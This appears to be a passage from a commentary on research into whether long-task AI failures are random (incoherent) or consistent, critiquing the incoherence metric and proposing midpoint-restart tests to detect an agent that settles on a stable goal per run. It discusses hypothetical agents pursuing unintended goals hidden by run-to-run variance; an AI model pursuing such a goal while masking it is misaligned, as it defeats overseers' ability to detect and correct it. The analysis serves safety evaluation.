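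| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The top two models are right equally often, but one keeps giving the same wrong answer while the other guesses.

In every task and model the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting, even when the researchers controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size varied. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones, and in an artificial task, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. The researchers conclude that failures on long tasks will more often look like accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

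This is useful evidence about long outputs, but incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is random, not the amount. The third model in the table is by far the most reliable and also the most incoherent. When a model only chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer, its incoherence equals its accuracy, so any improvement in accuracy raises its incoherence. A rising share may mean that training removes consistent errors faster than random ones, even as both become rarer.

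Bias doesn't necessarily indicate a wrong goal either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the network test every time, most likely because it lacked the skill. An agent would also fail consistently if every run used the same summary and that summary left out an instruction.

Variance between runs can hide a stable goal within each run. Suppose an early random draw leads an agent to pursue profit in half its runs and to reduce emissions in the other half, and the agent then keeps to that goal for thousands of steps. The results would vary greatly between runs even though the goal stayed the same within each one. Researchers could detect this by restarting each run many times from its midpoint. If the continuations of one run agree with each other but differ from those of another, the agent had settled on a goal in each run. Widely varying continuations of a single run would show that chance could still change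 the agent's course halfway through the task.
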